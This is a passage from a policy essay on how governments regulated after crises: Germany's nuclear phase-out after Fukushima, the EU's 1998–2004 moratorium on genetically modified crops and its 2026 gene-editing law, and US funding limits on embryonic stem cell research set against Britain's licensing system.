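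This was a blunt ban by most of the measures. It was permanent and covered every reactor, including those with no serious tsunami risk. The government's reactor safety experts reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, partly because no engineering review could rule out a disaster the country was unwilling to accept. The long timetable did give companies and customers time to adjust.

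Germany had regulated nuclear power for half a century before Fukushima, and it had already drawn up a ban. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in 2010, but after Fukushima it largely returned to the 2002 plan.

Other countries with long-established regulators saw the same accident and kept their reactors. France ordered extra emergency equipment and set up a rapid response force. The American regulator required plants to store portable pumps and generators and to improve their vents, after reviews found gaps in its oversight that outsiders had pointed out for years. Comparing these countries with Germany comes close to the matched comparison needed to test the fourth link, and it suggests that having rules did not decide the outcome. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear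 movement dating from the 1970s, a Green party that could win votes from both main parties, and an important state election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the accident. The Greens went on to lead that state's government.

People still disagree about whether Germany's exit from nuclear power was a mistake. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that coal and gas plants had replaced much of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Supporters reply that the exit helped build political support for renewable energy, an effect that is harder to measure.

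### How far preparation explains the results

| Case | In place before the incident | What the new law did | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dogs, 1991 | A 1989 law and a consultation on controlling all breeds | Banned four types and punished owners of any dangerous dog | The ban kills harmless dogs and misses most biters |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | A working regulator and a weakened bill | Required proof that drugs work | Fewer new drugs |
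| Enron and WorldCom, 2002 | Long-standing regulators and several old reform ideas | Set new duties for companies and auditors | Little evidence behind some duties, and high costs |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Long-standing regulators and an earlier phase-out law | Closed every reactor by a fixed date | More pollution from coal and gas |

Some rules were already in place in all four cases, yet two still led to a blunt ban. This is evidence against a strong version of the fourth link, that having rules is enough to prevent overreaction. We can't measure how much rules reduce the risk from four well-known cases.

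Speed of passage doesn't distinguish the good laws from the bad ones either. The dog law took about two months from the attack in Bradford, the drug law about three months from the newspaper story, the German exit less than four months from the accident, and Sarbanes-Oxley almost eight months from Enron's collapse.

The content of officials' preparations mattered more than whether they had prepared at all. Having a text ready made the drug law possible, but it also made Romano's untested requirements and the German phase-out easier to pass. A regulator that could judge individual products seems to have helped most. The FDA could approve one drug and refuse another, but British police had no reliable way to identify a dangerous dog before it bit somebody, so Parliament banned certain types of dog instead.

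This also suggests a rival explanation, that some hazards are easier to divide up than others. Political influence is another, since drug companies had enough allies in Congress to protect their patents, while pit bull owners had few in Parliament. Public values and the date of the next election probably explain Germany's response better than its nuclear safety rules do. Governments also sometimes learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. Birkland (2009) notes that the United States remade much of its emergency management after the attacks of September 2001, then appeared unable to cope with Hurricane Katrina four years later.

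## The EU moratorium on genetically modified crops

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops or foods, meaning products of plants whose DNA scientists have altered, usually by adding a gene from another species. As in the backlash cycle, public alarm led to a halt on a whole class of products, but the EU had not delayed regulation. When the first modified harvest reached European ports, a six-year-old law already required officials to approve each modified organism before anyone could sell it.

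### The law of 1990

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) set up a system of approval product by product. A company that wanted to sell a modified organism had to send an assessment of its risks to the authorities of the country where it would first go on sale. The application then went through up to four steps:

1. The national authority had 90 days to reject it or to send it, with a favourable opinion, to the European Commission, the EU's executive.
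2. The other member states had 60 days to object and give their reasons. If none did, the first country gave its written consent and the company could sell the product throughout the EU.
3. If the countries could not settle an objection, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national representatives. They voted by qualified majority, a system in which larger countries have more votes and a simple majority is not enough.
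4. If the committee did not support the draft, it went to the Council, where ministers from each country vote. If the ministers had not acted within three months, the Commission had to adopt its own draft.

Once a product had consent, a country could ban it only provisionally, and only if the country had good reason to think the product endangered health or the environment. The EU had to review any such ban within three months.

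This is close to what advocates of early rules recommend. Officials wrote the law before there was much to regulate, and it required them to judge each product separately and loosen controls step by step as evidence came in. The law also worked for a while. The EU approved fourteen modified plants, eleven of them crops, before 1998, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. EU* (2005).

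### Mad cow disease and the soya shipments

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". Ministers had told the public for years that British beef was safe. Early estimates of the possible death toll ran as high as 100,000. By 2005 the disease had killed 149 people in Britain, and officials had ordered the slaughter of about 4.5 million cattle. In a 2002 survey that Pew cites, 14 per cent of Europeans trusted national public bodies to tell the truth about biotechnology, while 46 per cent trusted environmental organisations.

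Two weeks after the announcement, the Commission approved imports of a soya bean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller. It did not require food labels. American exporters mixed modified and ordinary beans, and the first shipments arrived late in 1996. Many processed foods contain soya, so shoppers had no way to avoid the new beans. The political scientist Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, identifies these shipments as the link between the beef scandal and genetic modification. Greenpeace was then starting its first Europe-wide campaign against GM food, and its story of foreign companies forcing risky food on consumers was easy to believe. British officials' assurances about GM food reminded many people of the earlier ones about beef.

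The most prominent incident in this case was therefore unrelated to GM crops, which governments later restricted, and nobody had shown that GM food had made any European ill.

Arguments that had previously arisen in one country at a time now began almost everywhere at once. In Austria, a mishandled field trial caused a scandal in 1996, and more than 1.2 million people signed a petition against GM food in April 1997. News of Dolly, the cloned sheep, spread unease about biotechnology in February 1997. In Britain, the researcher Arpad Pusztai said on television in 1998 that modified potatoes had harmed rats, and his institute dismissed him. When a group of scientists publicly supported him in February 1999, GM food led the British news for more than a week. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, later judged his study badly flawed, but by then every major British supermarket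 chain had promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food.

Governments acted individually before they acted together. Early in 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a modified maize that the Commission had just approved with little support from member states. France and Greece banned types of modified rapeseed in 1998. Applications stopped moving through the expert committees that year, and the last approval came in October.

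Ministers announced the halt at a meeting on 24 and 25 June 1999, weeks after a scandal over dioxin in Belgian meat. They agreed on a revision of the 1990 law, but Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared it inadequate. These five countries said they would try to have "any new authorisation for growing and placing on the market suspended" until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain (quoted in Wüger, 2006, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*).

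According to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*, Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden made a similar statement. In a text published by the Folketing, the Danish parliament, ministers promised not to authorise any GMO until it had been shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment.

### How five governments stopped the approvals

The EU then had fifteen members with 87 votes between them, and a qualified majority required 62. The five governments that promised to suspend approvals had 30 votes. The other ten had 57, so the ministers could not approve anything without votes from the five.

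By law, however, the five governments could not stop an approval either. If the Council deadlocked, the Commission had to adopt its own proposal, so the default was approval. The halt lasted because the Commission stopped using that default. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel concluded that approvals had stopped because of acts or omissions by the five governments, the Commission, or both.

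Wüger describes how opposing governments also held up applications by repeatedly asking companies for more information. Some products passed every stage, but the national authority that had started the process did not issue its consent, although the directive said that it "shall" do so. The Commission could have taken these governments to the European Court of Justice, as it could those with unjustified national bans, but it held back.

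Several things help explain why. The Commission had overridden governments on the maize, which led to more national bans. In February 1997 the European Parliament threatened to dismiss the Commission over its handling of BSE. In March 1999 the whole Commission resigned over a separate mismanagement scandal, so a caretaker team was in charge when ministers made their declarations in June. By then, eleven of the fifteen governments had asked for more caution, and a Commission accused of being remote from voters had little to gain by overruling them.

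The EU was also rewriting the law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive amending Directive 90/220/EEC* (1998) dates from February 1998, eight months before the last approval. The revision gave every government that disliked GM crops a respectable reason to wait for the new version, though reformers would normally see revising the law as good practice.

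The approval law made a halt easier. A government has to pass and defend a ban to stop a technology that needs no permission. When every product needs approval, officials can stop the whole technology by withholding it. An early licensing law therefore allows a government to act on individual products, but also to halt all of them quickly.

By the three measures of bluntness, the halt was broad but less extreme than its reputation. It covered every new modified crop, whatever the plant or the gene, including thirteen that already had favourable opinions from the EU's scientific committee. Products with earlier approvals stayed on the market, and imports of Monsanto's soya continued. Highly refined foods such as oil from GM plants could still reach the shops by a simpler route. The five governments said the halt should last until labelling and tracing rules were adopted. The other group's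 condition was much worse, because it required proof that a product would never cause harm, which no study can provide.

### What better rules could fix

The new rules came in two parts. The first, the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), replaced the 1990 law, required companies to monitor their products after approval, and put a time limit on each consent. The opposing governments still refused to lift the halt because they wanted the labelling and tracing rules they had demanded in 1999. Seifert reports that they also wanted rules on liability for damage.

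Two regulations followed in 2003 and took effect in April 2004. Companies had to label food made from GM plants even if no modified DNA remained in it, unless the modified material was accidental and under 0.9 per cent. They also had to keep records so officials could trace each product back through the supply chain. The European Food Safety Authority, set up in 2002 after the food scandals, took over the scientific assessment. In May 2004 the Commission approved a canned sweetcorn from the Swiss company Syngenta, which ended the halt.

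These changes show fairly clearly what the 1990 law had lacked. The law applied only to living organisms that could reproduce, so it covered a modified maize seed but not the flour made from it. It had no system for tracing products, and its scientific advice came from committees close to a Commission that people no longer trusted. A government could restrict an approved product only by claiming a risk to health or the environment, so ministers whose voters simply didn't want GM crops had to present that objection as a scientific one.

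Better-drafted rules might have prevented some of the trouble. If labels had been compulsory when the soya arrived, Greenpeace would have lost its best argument, that people were eating the beans without knowing it. However, the EU had begun to close the gap in its labelling rules in 1997, more than a year before approvals stopped, and this did not calm the public.

The years after 2004 are a better test, because most of the missing provisions were in place by then. Governments were still divided. Seifert counts six approvals up to mid-2006, and the Commission made each one by default because ministers could not reach a majority. The five that followed the sweetcorn covered only import and processing, not planting in Europe. In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to make five countries lift their national bans, and a qualified majority voted to keep them.

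The new labels also didn't give shoppers much choice. Pew found few if any labelled GM foods on sale more than a year later, because manufacturers had switched ingredients to avoid the label. No law could have restored the trust that officials lost over beef, or given shoppers a reason to want crops that mainly benefited farmers and seed companies. Some people also objected to the technology itself, including Prince Charles, who thought it took humanity into realms that belong to God.

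Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. Spain was under the same directive as Austria, but its farmers started to grow modified maize commercially in 1998 while Austria was banning it. Portugal and Finland, also under the directive, had little public controversy. The United States had no special statute for GM crops and relied on agencies that already regulated food, pesticides and plants. In 2000, StarLink, a modified maize approved only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. American officials dealt with StarLink and left other GM crops alone.

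Europe halted genetically modified crops without an accident, even though it had a special law for them, while the United States had an accident and no special law but did not impose a ban. The United States still had rules, and most Americans trusted its regulators, which had experienced staff. The comparison suggests that trust in the people applying a law can matter more than whether lawmakers wrote a special one in time.

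### What the halt cost

European research on GM crops shrank along with the market. In 2003 the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that applications for field trials of GM plants had fallen by 76 per cent since 1998. Other sources give 87 per cent, probably because they compare different years.

The halt did not apply to field trials, which each country authorises on its own. Companies had less reason to test crops they could not expect to sell, and activists were destroying test plots, especially in France. The fall in trials therefore reflects general hostility to the crops as well as the ministers' decision.

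The halt caused only part of the lost trade. Before 1997 the United States sold Europe about $300 million worth of maize a year, or 4 per cent of its maize exports. By 2004 Europe's share was below 0.1 per cent. But American farmers had largely stopped shipping bulk maize to Europe in 1997, a year before approvals stopped, because their shipments included varieties that the EU had not yet approved. The halt prolonged and worsened this problem as American farmers adopted more new varieties. Soya exports to Europe fell too, but Pew thinks cheaper Brazilian beans were the more likely reason.

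The Bush administration also blamed European policy when several countries in southern Africa refused American food aid containing genetically modified maize during a famine. European officials strongly rejected the charge. African governments had their own concerns about modified grain, which could plausibly have included losing European customers.

### What the World Trade Organization decided

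The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a complaint to the WTO in May 2003. EU lawyers denied that there had been a moratorium, because no institution had formally adopted one. A WTO panel published its findings in September 2006 (*European Communities*, 2006).

The WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up. The moratorium had caused "undue delay", which breached the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. The panel found the same breach for 24 of the 27 individual products that the complainants had listed. It also ruled against all nine national bans, imposed by six countries. The agreement lets a country restrict a product provisionally when there is too little evidence to assess the risk, but this exception did not apply because the EU's own scientists had already assessed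 the products.

The ruling was much narrower than supporters on either side tended to suggest. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary published by the American Society of International Law, points out that the panel did not decide whether GM food is safe or whether the EU's approval system is lawful. The complainants had not challenged the approval system. The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural delay rather than a safety measure, so it did not have to ask whether science justified the moratorium.

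The panel told the EU to end the moratorium only "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. Approvals had resumed two years earlier, so little changed. After a draft of the ruling leaked, Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* quoted a reaction calling it "largely of historical interest".

### The case for the moratorium as precaution

Defenders of the halt can point to the precautionary principle, which has been part of the EU treaties' provisions on the environment since 1993. In 1999 the six governments cited it by article number. The WTO panel declined to say whether the principle is also a general principle of international law, because the question was unsettled and the case did not depend on it.

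The best scientific argument for precaution is that a government may be unable to recall a harmful plant after releasing it, because plants reproduce and cross borders. The 1990 law gave this as a reason for regulating. After BSE, governments also had fresh evidence that official experts could be confident and wrong about food. According to a study by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, EU lawyers told the WTO panel that members had a right to keep GM products off the market until officials had carefully assessed the risks.

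Seifert defends the moratorium on democratic grounds. He argues that newspapers and campaigners informed people about a change in their food that few had noticed, and that governments then took their voters' objections to Brussels. In his view, this served much of the purpose of the common European public debate that the EU is often said to lack. The result was a stricter law that still allowed approvals, though many campaigners wanted none.

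Critics can reply that the moratorium failed the EU's own standards. In February 2000 the Commission published guidance on the precautionary principle, under which precautionary measures should be proportionate to the level of protection sought, consistent with similar measures, and open to revision as the science develops. A halt on every product, including those that the EU's scientists had already cleared, is hard to call proportionate. The risk of irreversible effects is a good reason for care over seeds that farmers will plant, but it doesn't apply in the same way to products such as canned sweetcorn, which can't reproduce.

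The halt is easier to defend as a pause for writing labelling rules, because it had a stated purpose and voters had a fair complaint, but writing those rules did not require stopping all approvals. Under the 1990 law, officials could already require labels on whole beans and grain as a condition of consent, though not on flour or oil made from them. They could have approved crops with those labels while ministers finished the remaining rules.

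The democratic defence of the moratorium is stronger than the scientific one, since a country may reasonably refuse a product that its people don't want. But five governments used a procedure meant to assess safety to impose their voters' preferences on Spain as well.

### From the moratorium to the gene-editing law

Since 2015, EU member states have been able to prohibit or restrict the growing of an approved GM crop on their own territory for reasons such as land use, farm policy or the economic effects on other farmers. They no longer have to claim a safety risk. By October of that year, seventeen countries had used this right, along with regions such as Scotland and Wallonia. If the objection was cultural, as Kahan and colleagues would suspect, this change addressed it more directly than more testing could.

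Lifting the moratorium did not lead to widespread planting of GM crops in the EU. The only one that EU farmers have grown commercially on any scale is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the moratorium. The Commission approved only one new crop for planting afterwards, a potato grown for industrial starch, in 2010. Its maker withdrew it within two years.

A distinction made in the 1990 directive later affected a different technology. The directive exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders change a plant's DNA without adding genes from elsewhere, because the methods were old and had long safety records. For decades, breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals and kept any useful mutants. The 2001 law left the exemption in place.

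Gene editing, which spread after 2012, lets scientists make a specific change at a chosen place in the DNA. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, compared it to a surgical scalpel, while others have likened the older methods of moving genes between species to a blacksmith's hammer (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

A French farmers' union that had led the campaign against GM crops took the question to court. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. A plant with one deliberate mutation therefore needed full GM approval, even though a plant with many random mutations from radiation could be sold without it.

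The law was also very hard to enforce. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) states that laboratories cannot distinguish some gene-edited plants from those with natural mutations. It repeats the conclusion of a 2021 Commission study that the existing GM law was "not fit for the purpose" of regulating such plants.

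The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it on 17 June 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. It divides gene-edited plants into two categories, which the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* summarises:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding | All other gene-edited plants the law covers |
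| Before sale | Officials check that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and approval under GM law |
| Labels | On seed only | On seed and food, as for other GM products |

A plant edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the edit. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Crops containing genes from unrelated species, which were the subject of the original dispute, stay under the old rules, as do gene-edited animals and microorganisms. According to a European Parliament summary, member states may still refuse category 2 plants.

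The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling and almost thirty years after the last approval before the halt. Until then, every gene-edited plant remains under the old GM rules.

The moratorium accounts for only part of that time. The court was interpreting an exemption that dates from the 1990 law, which was written before anyone could edit a gene in this way. This gives some support to Dickinson and Frazier's fear that early statutes will outlast their reasons. But the moratorium and the public hostility behind it made the law much harder to change. The Commission took three years after the ruling to finish its study and two more to propose anything.

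Claire Robinson of the campaign group GMWatch and the geneticist Michael Antoniou still see reasons for caution, and they sent the Commission their objections in September. In *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026), they point out that the first article still commits the EU to the precautionary principle, and they argue that the regulation's criteria for treating a gene-edited plant as conventional are not enough by themselves.

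## Limits on US funding for embryonic stem cell research

The US rules on embryo research made refusal the default, whereas the EU's 1990 law on GM crops made approval the default. US officials could therefore block a whole field by doing nothing, and they did so for thirteen years. The United States has limited funding for this research in some way for most of the past fifty years, and none of the limits was a response to an accident. Supporters of the limits object to experiments that harm or destroy human embryos, however carefully scientists carry them out.

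The dispute began with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory and place the embryo in a woman's womb. It later spread to embryonic stem cells, which scientists take from embryos a few days old. These cells can multiply indefinitely and turn into any tissue in the body, so researchers hope to use them to repair damaged organs. Taking the cells normally destroys the embryo, but one embryo can supply a "line" of cells that laboratories copy and share for years. Americans have long argued about whether the government may pay for work on such lines.

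### A review rule with no board

In August 1975 the federal health department ruled that it would not fund any research on human IVF until an ethics board had reviewed the proposal. Few people noticed, since the main controversy at the time was research on aborted fetuses, which had drawn protests in Washington, and officials did not expect IVF to produce a pregnancy soon.

This was a good early rule on paper. It came three years before the first IVF birth, banned nothing, and left experts to judge each proposal. But the department did not appoint the board until September 1977. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) acknowledged that the rule amounted to "a de facto moratorium" on federal support until the board was appointed.

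The board's first IVF case was an application from Vanderbilt University. Before the board decided, doctors in England delivered Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, in July 1978, and the health secretary asked the board to consider IVF in general. The board held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions. In May 1979 it concluded that IVF research was ethically acceptable on certain conditions. For example, donors of eggs and sperm had to consent, and researchers could not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The members wrote that a broad prohibition would be "neither justified nor wise". They added that by "acceptable" they meant "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted".

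The health secretary never acted on the report. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a presidential bioethics commission, the physician Robert Cook-Deegan explains that in 1980 the government diverted the board's budget to an earlier presidential bioethics commission, which could write reports but not review grant applications. The board closed, but the rule still required its review, so the department could not fund any IVF research.

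Any health secretary could have ended this by appointing a new board. Otis Bowen, who served under President Reagan, intended to, but left office just before he was to sign the charter. According to Cook-Deegan, secretaries who declined to act usually wanted to spare the president a controversy. Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Cook-Deegan counts this episode as a ban, and remarks that people sometimes use "moratorium" to mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

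The rule restricted only federal funding. When the board reported, Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* said that Louise Brown could not have been born in the United States, because without grants experimentation had "virtually ceased". But doctors in Norfolk, Virginia, delivered the first American IVF baby in December 1981 without federal money, and fertility clinics grew into an industry funded by patients' fees. In 1988 a congressional research office warned that the moratorium had deprived the government of its most direct means of preventing bad practice in IVF. Because it did not fund the work, the government also lost most of its ability to find out what the clinics were doing.

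### A ban that expires every year

The opening for federal funding in 1993 did not last long. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began to receive applications but had no guidelines for judging them, so it set up an expert panel. That autumn the press reported that researchers at George Washington University had "cloned" a human embryo, and NIH became more cautious still. The panel recommended funding some embryo research, including, in limited circumstances, the creation of embryos for research. In December 1994, within hours of NIH's advisers endorsing the report, President Clinton ruled out federal funding for creating embryos. Republicans had won both houses of Congress a month earlier, and in January 1996 Congress blocked funding for the other embryo research the panel had recommended.

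The Dickey-Wicker amendment, named after two Republican congressmen, forbids the health department to fund the creation of human embryos for research, or any research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk" beyond a low limit. Its sponsors attached it to the department's annual spending bill, so it lapses every year, and Congress has renewed it every time.

Dickey-Wicker therefore effectively has the kind of sunset clause that Dickinson and Frazier recommend, yet it has lasted thirty years. But the rule is part of a law that Congress must pass to keep several departments running. Opponents would have to put that law at risk to remove the rule, while supporters only have to leave the wording alone. A sunset clause works much better if Congress has to vote on the rule separately.

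In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells for the first time, with funding from the biotechnology company Geron. In January 1999 the health department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, advised that a stem cell is not an embryo. Under that reading, the Dickey-Wicker amendment barred federal money for extracting the cells but allowed it for studying cells others had extracted. NIH published guidelines in August 2000 and planned to consider the first proposals the following March. By then George W. Bush was president, and his administration put the process on hold.

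### The cut-off of 9 August 2001

President Bush announced his own policy in a televised speech on 9 August 2001. The government would fund research on stem cell lines that already existed that day, because for the embryos used to make them "the life and death decision has already been made". It would not fund research on later lines, since that would reward the destruction of more embryos.

Bush said more than 60 lines existed. NIH eventually listed 78 as eligible, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Some failed to grow, and some belonged to companies or foreign laboratories that did not share them. Laboratories had also grown the lines with mouse cells, which made them less suitable for treating patients. The policy sounded like a compromise in August 2001, but its effect became more restrictive each year as scientists made better lines that federal grants could not support.

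This policy, often called a ban, provided the first federal funding that embryonic stem cell research had ever received. It was narrower than Clinton's plan, which had never funded any research. Scientists could use private money for any work they liked, as long as they kept it separate. In practice, they had to raise the money and set up a second laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because of the policy.

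Congress twice passed bills to fund research on newer stem cell lines from embryos that fertility patients no longer wanted. Bush vetoed the first in July 2006, the first veto of his presidency, and the second in June 2007. Neither bill had the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to override a veto.

### The Obama order, the injunction and the pause of 2026

President Obama lifted Bush's restriction by executive order on 9 March 2009. Dickey-Wicker stayed in force, so the new policy rested on the 1999 legal reading. Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells challenged the policy in *Sherley v. Sebelius*, arguing that it made them compete for grants with research that Congress had forbidden. On 23 August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, found that they would probably win and blocked the funding. He reasoned that work on a stem cell line is part of the research that destroyed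 the embryo, an argument that would also have ruled out all the embryonic stem cell research funded under Bush.

NIH told its own scientists to stop their experiments. An appeals court suspended the court order after seventeen days, and in April 2011 it ruled by two votes to one that the amendment was ambiguous and NIH's reading of it was reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013, ending more than two years in which federal funding for the research depended on how judges read one sentence in a spending bill.

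The most recent restrictions began with fetal tissue, which is distinct from embryonic stem cells. By September 2025, NIH seemed to be moving towards a complete ban on funding fetal tissue research, according to the blog post *NIH fetal tissue research ban unfolding; hESC work next?* (2025), and Republican members of Congress had asked President Trump to ban embryonic stem cell research as well. In January 2026, NIH stopped funding any research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions. The next day, it stopped adding new embryonic stem cell lines to the list that federally funded scientists may use, FASEB's *Washington Update* reported.

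The second step changed little at first. NIH (2026) noted that scientists can still use the 503 lines on its list, and that it had approved no new one since December 2023. It gave a scientific reason for the step. Researchers can now turn ordinary adult cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and NIH wanted to know whether these could replace embryonic cells. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) replied in April that scientists still need embryonic cells as the standard for checking the substitutes. It added that treatments made from embryonic cells had reached the last stage of clinical trials for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy. Comments closed on 24 April, and in June NIH's stem cell website still showed the pause.

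| Rule | What it stopped | What could go on | Way to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review rule with no board, 1980–93 | Federal money for IVF research | Private research and treatment | A health secretary could appoint a board |
| Dickey-Wicker, since 1996 | Federal money for creating or destroying embryos | Private and state-funded work | Lapses yearly, but Congress always renews it |
| Bush policy, 2001–09 | Federal money for lines made after the cut-off | Federal work on older lines, and all private work | None stated |
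| NIH pause, since January 2026 | New lines for federally funded work | Work on 503 approved lines | End of a review with no date |

None of these rules is a blunt ban like Britain's dog law, since anyone with private money could continue the research. Comparing their scope with the hazard is harder, because people disagree about what the hazard is. People who think destroying an embryo is a grave wrong will find Dickey-Wicker well targeted, and perhaps too weak because it lets private laboratories continue, while those who think a few-day-old embryo has little moral standing will think the restriction addresses no hazard.

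### What the limits did to American research

In 2004, 59 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research and gave priority to work that the federal government would not fund. In 2020, eleven years after Obama lifted the Bush restriction, voters narrowly passed Proposition 14, which continued the program with another $5.5 billion. By then CIRM, the state agency that spends the money, had turned to many other kinds of treatment. In September 2026 it described its support for families in clinical trials, including one at Stanford for a rare childhood brain cancer (CIRM, 2026).

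Two studies measured the effect of the 2001 policy on science, and at first they appear to disagree. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern compared research on embryonic stem cells with research on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists had made the breakthrough in both fields in 1998, but no special funding rule applied to RNA interference. For each field, the economists counted how often American and foreign scientists cited a set of founding papers each year (16 papers for stem cells).

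In an invented example, foreign citations to the stem cell papers double after 2001, and American citations to RNA interference papers grow as fast as foreign ones. American citations to the stem cell papers should then double as well, say from 100 to 200. If they reach only 125, they fall 37.5 per cent short of the expected number.

The actual shortfall in American output was 35 to 40 per cent. Most of it came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, probably because they could find other money. Scientists with foreign partners were also less affected.

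In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted all 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect from the funding limits. Americans took part in 34 per cent of these papers, compared with 31 per cent of papers on other stem cells and 34 per cent of papers on RNA interference.

The two results fit together fairly well. Only 42 papers on these cells appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so a lag in those years barely affects a total that runs to 2010. The 34 per cent share may also make the policy look less harmful than it was, because a country that had opened the field could have expected a larger lead. Both studies found that the work moved. States supplied $250 million in 2007 alone, and California produced 30 per cent of the American papers. In states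 that never funded the research, output fell after 2007. Nearly 30 per cent of American papers had a foreign co-author, usually from a country with looser rules.

Countries with tighter rules on the research itself, such as Germany and Japan, did much worse. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues put in this group produced 27 per cent of the papers on other stem cells but only 11 per cent of those on embryonic ones. Some of them also had strong cultural objections, so the gap does not reflect the laws alone. But it suggests that limiting public money does far less damage than prohibition, at least in a rich country with wealthy states and donors.

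### How Britain licensed embryo research

In 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider IVF and embryo research. Its report of July 1984 recommended that Parliament set up a licensing authority and make it a crime to experiment on embryos without a licence, or on any embryo more than 14 days old. At about that age the first trace of the spine appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a limit in days because it would be easy to apply, even if scientists kept arguing about when an embryo begins to matter. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos.

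Parliament was at first hostile to embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill from Enoch Powell that would have ended it, and the bill failed only because opponents used up the time for debate. Doctors and scientists then set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected clinics and approved projects while the government consulted. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act passed that year, and a statutory authority began work in 1991.

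The Act covered both private and public research, which no American rule did. It allowed research only for listed purposes, mostly to do with infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. In response to stem cell research, ministers issued regulations that added research on serious diseases to the list. Both houses of Parliament approved these by large majorities around the end of 2000, some months before Bush's speech. British scientists later contributed to 8 per cent of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 6 per cent on other stem cells.

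### Licensing or abortion politics?

An early start does not explain why Britain, with its licensing law, had a calmer time than the United States, which started earlier. The United States had a review rule in 1975, a working board in 1977 and a proposed 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock recommended one. American officials then let the board lapse because the government was unwilling to use the process it had.

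Opposition to abortion is the most likely reason. Hoke notes in *New Funds Possible for Embryo Research* that the moratorium coincided with the presidencies of Reagan and George H. W. Bush, whose administrations opposed abortion. Expert advice carried little weight. Fletcher recounts in *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics* that a panel voted 18 to 3 in favour of funding transplants of fetal tissue, but in 1989 the health secretary extended the moratorium on them "indefinitely". A former spokesperson for the US Catholic bishops, writing for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, gave opponents' reason for ignoring such panels, arguing that they worked from moral premises that the administrations they advised did not share. That is a fair point, because a licensing board can judge whether an experiment is safe but has no special authority to say what an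 embryo is worth.

In Britain, Parliament legalised abortion in 1967 by a free vote, in which parties let their members decide for themselves, and it treated embryo research the same way. No party made either subject part of its identity. Yet the 1985 vote shows that British opposition was strong, so abortion politics can't be the whole explanation. Before MPs voted again, they could look at five years of research supervised by the voluntary authority, and by then scientists were using embryo research to help couples avoid passing on serious inherited diseases. Licensing may well have changed some minds, though an election had also replaced many MPs.

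Germany also passed a law in 1990, which made research that harms embryos a crime, partly because of the memory of Nazi medicine. In 2002, the German parliament allowed scientists to import stem cell lines, but only those made before 1 January of that year, a cut-off much like Bush's. Early legislation can therefore either license research or ban it, depending on what lawmakers already believe.

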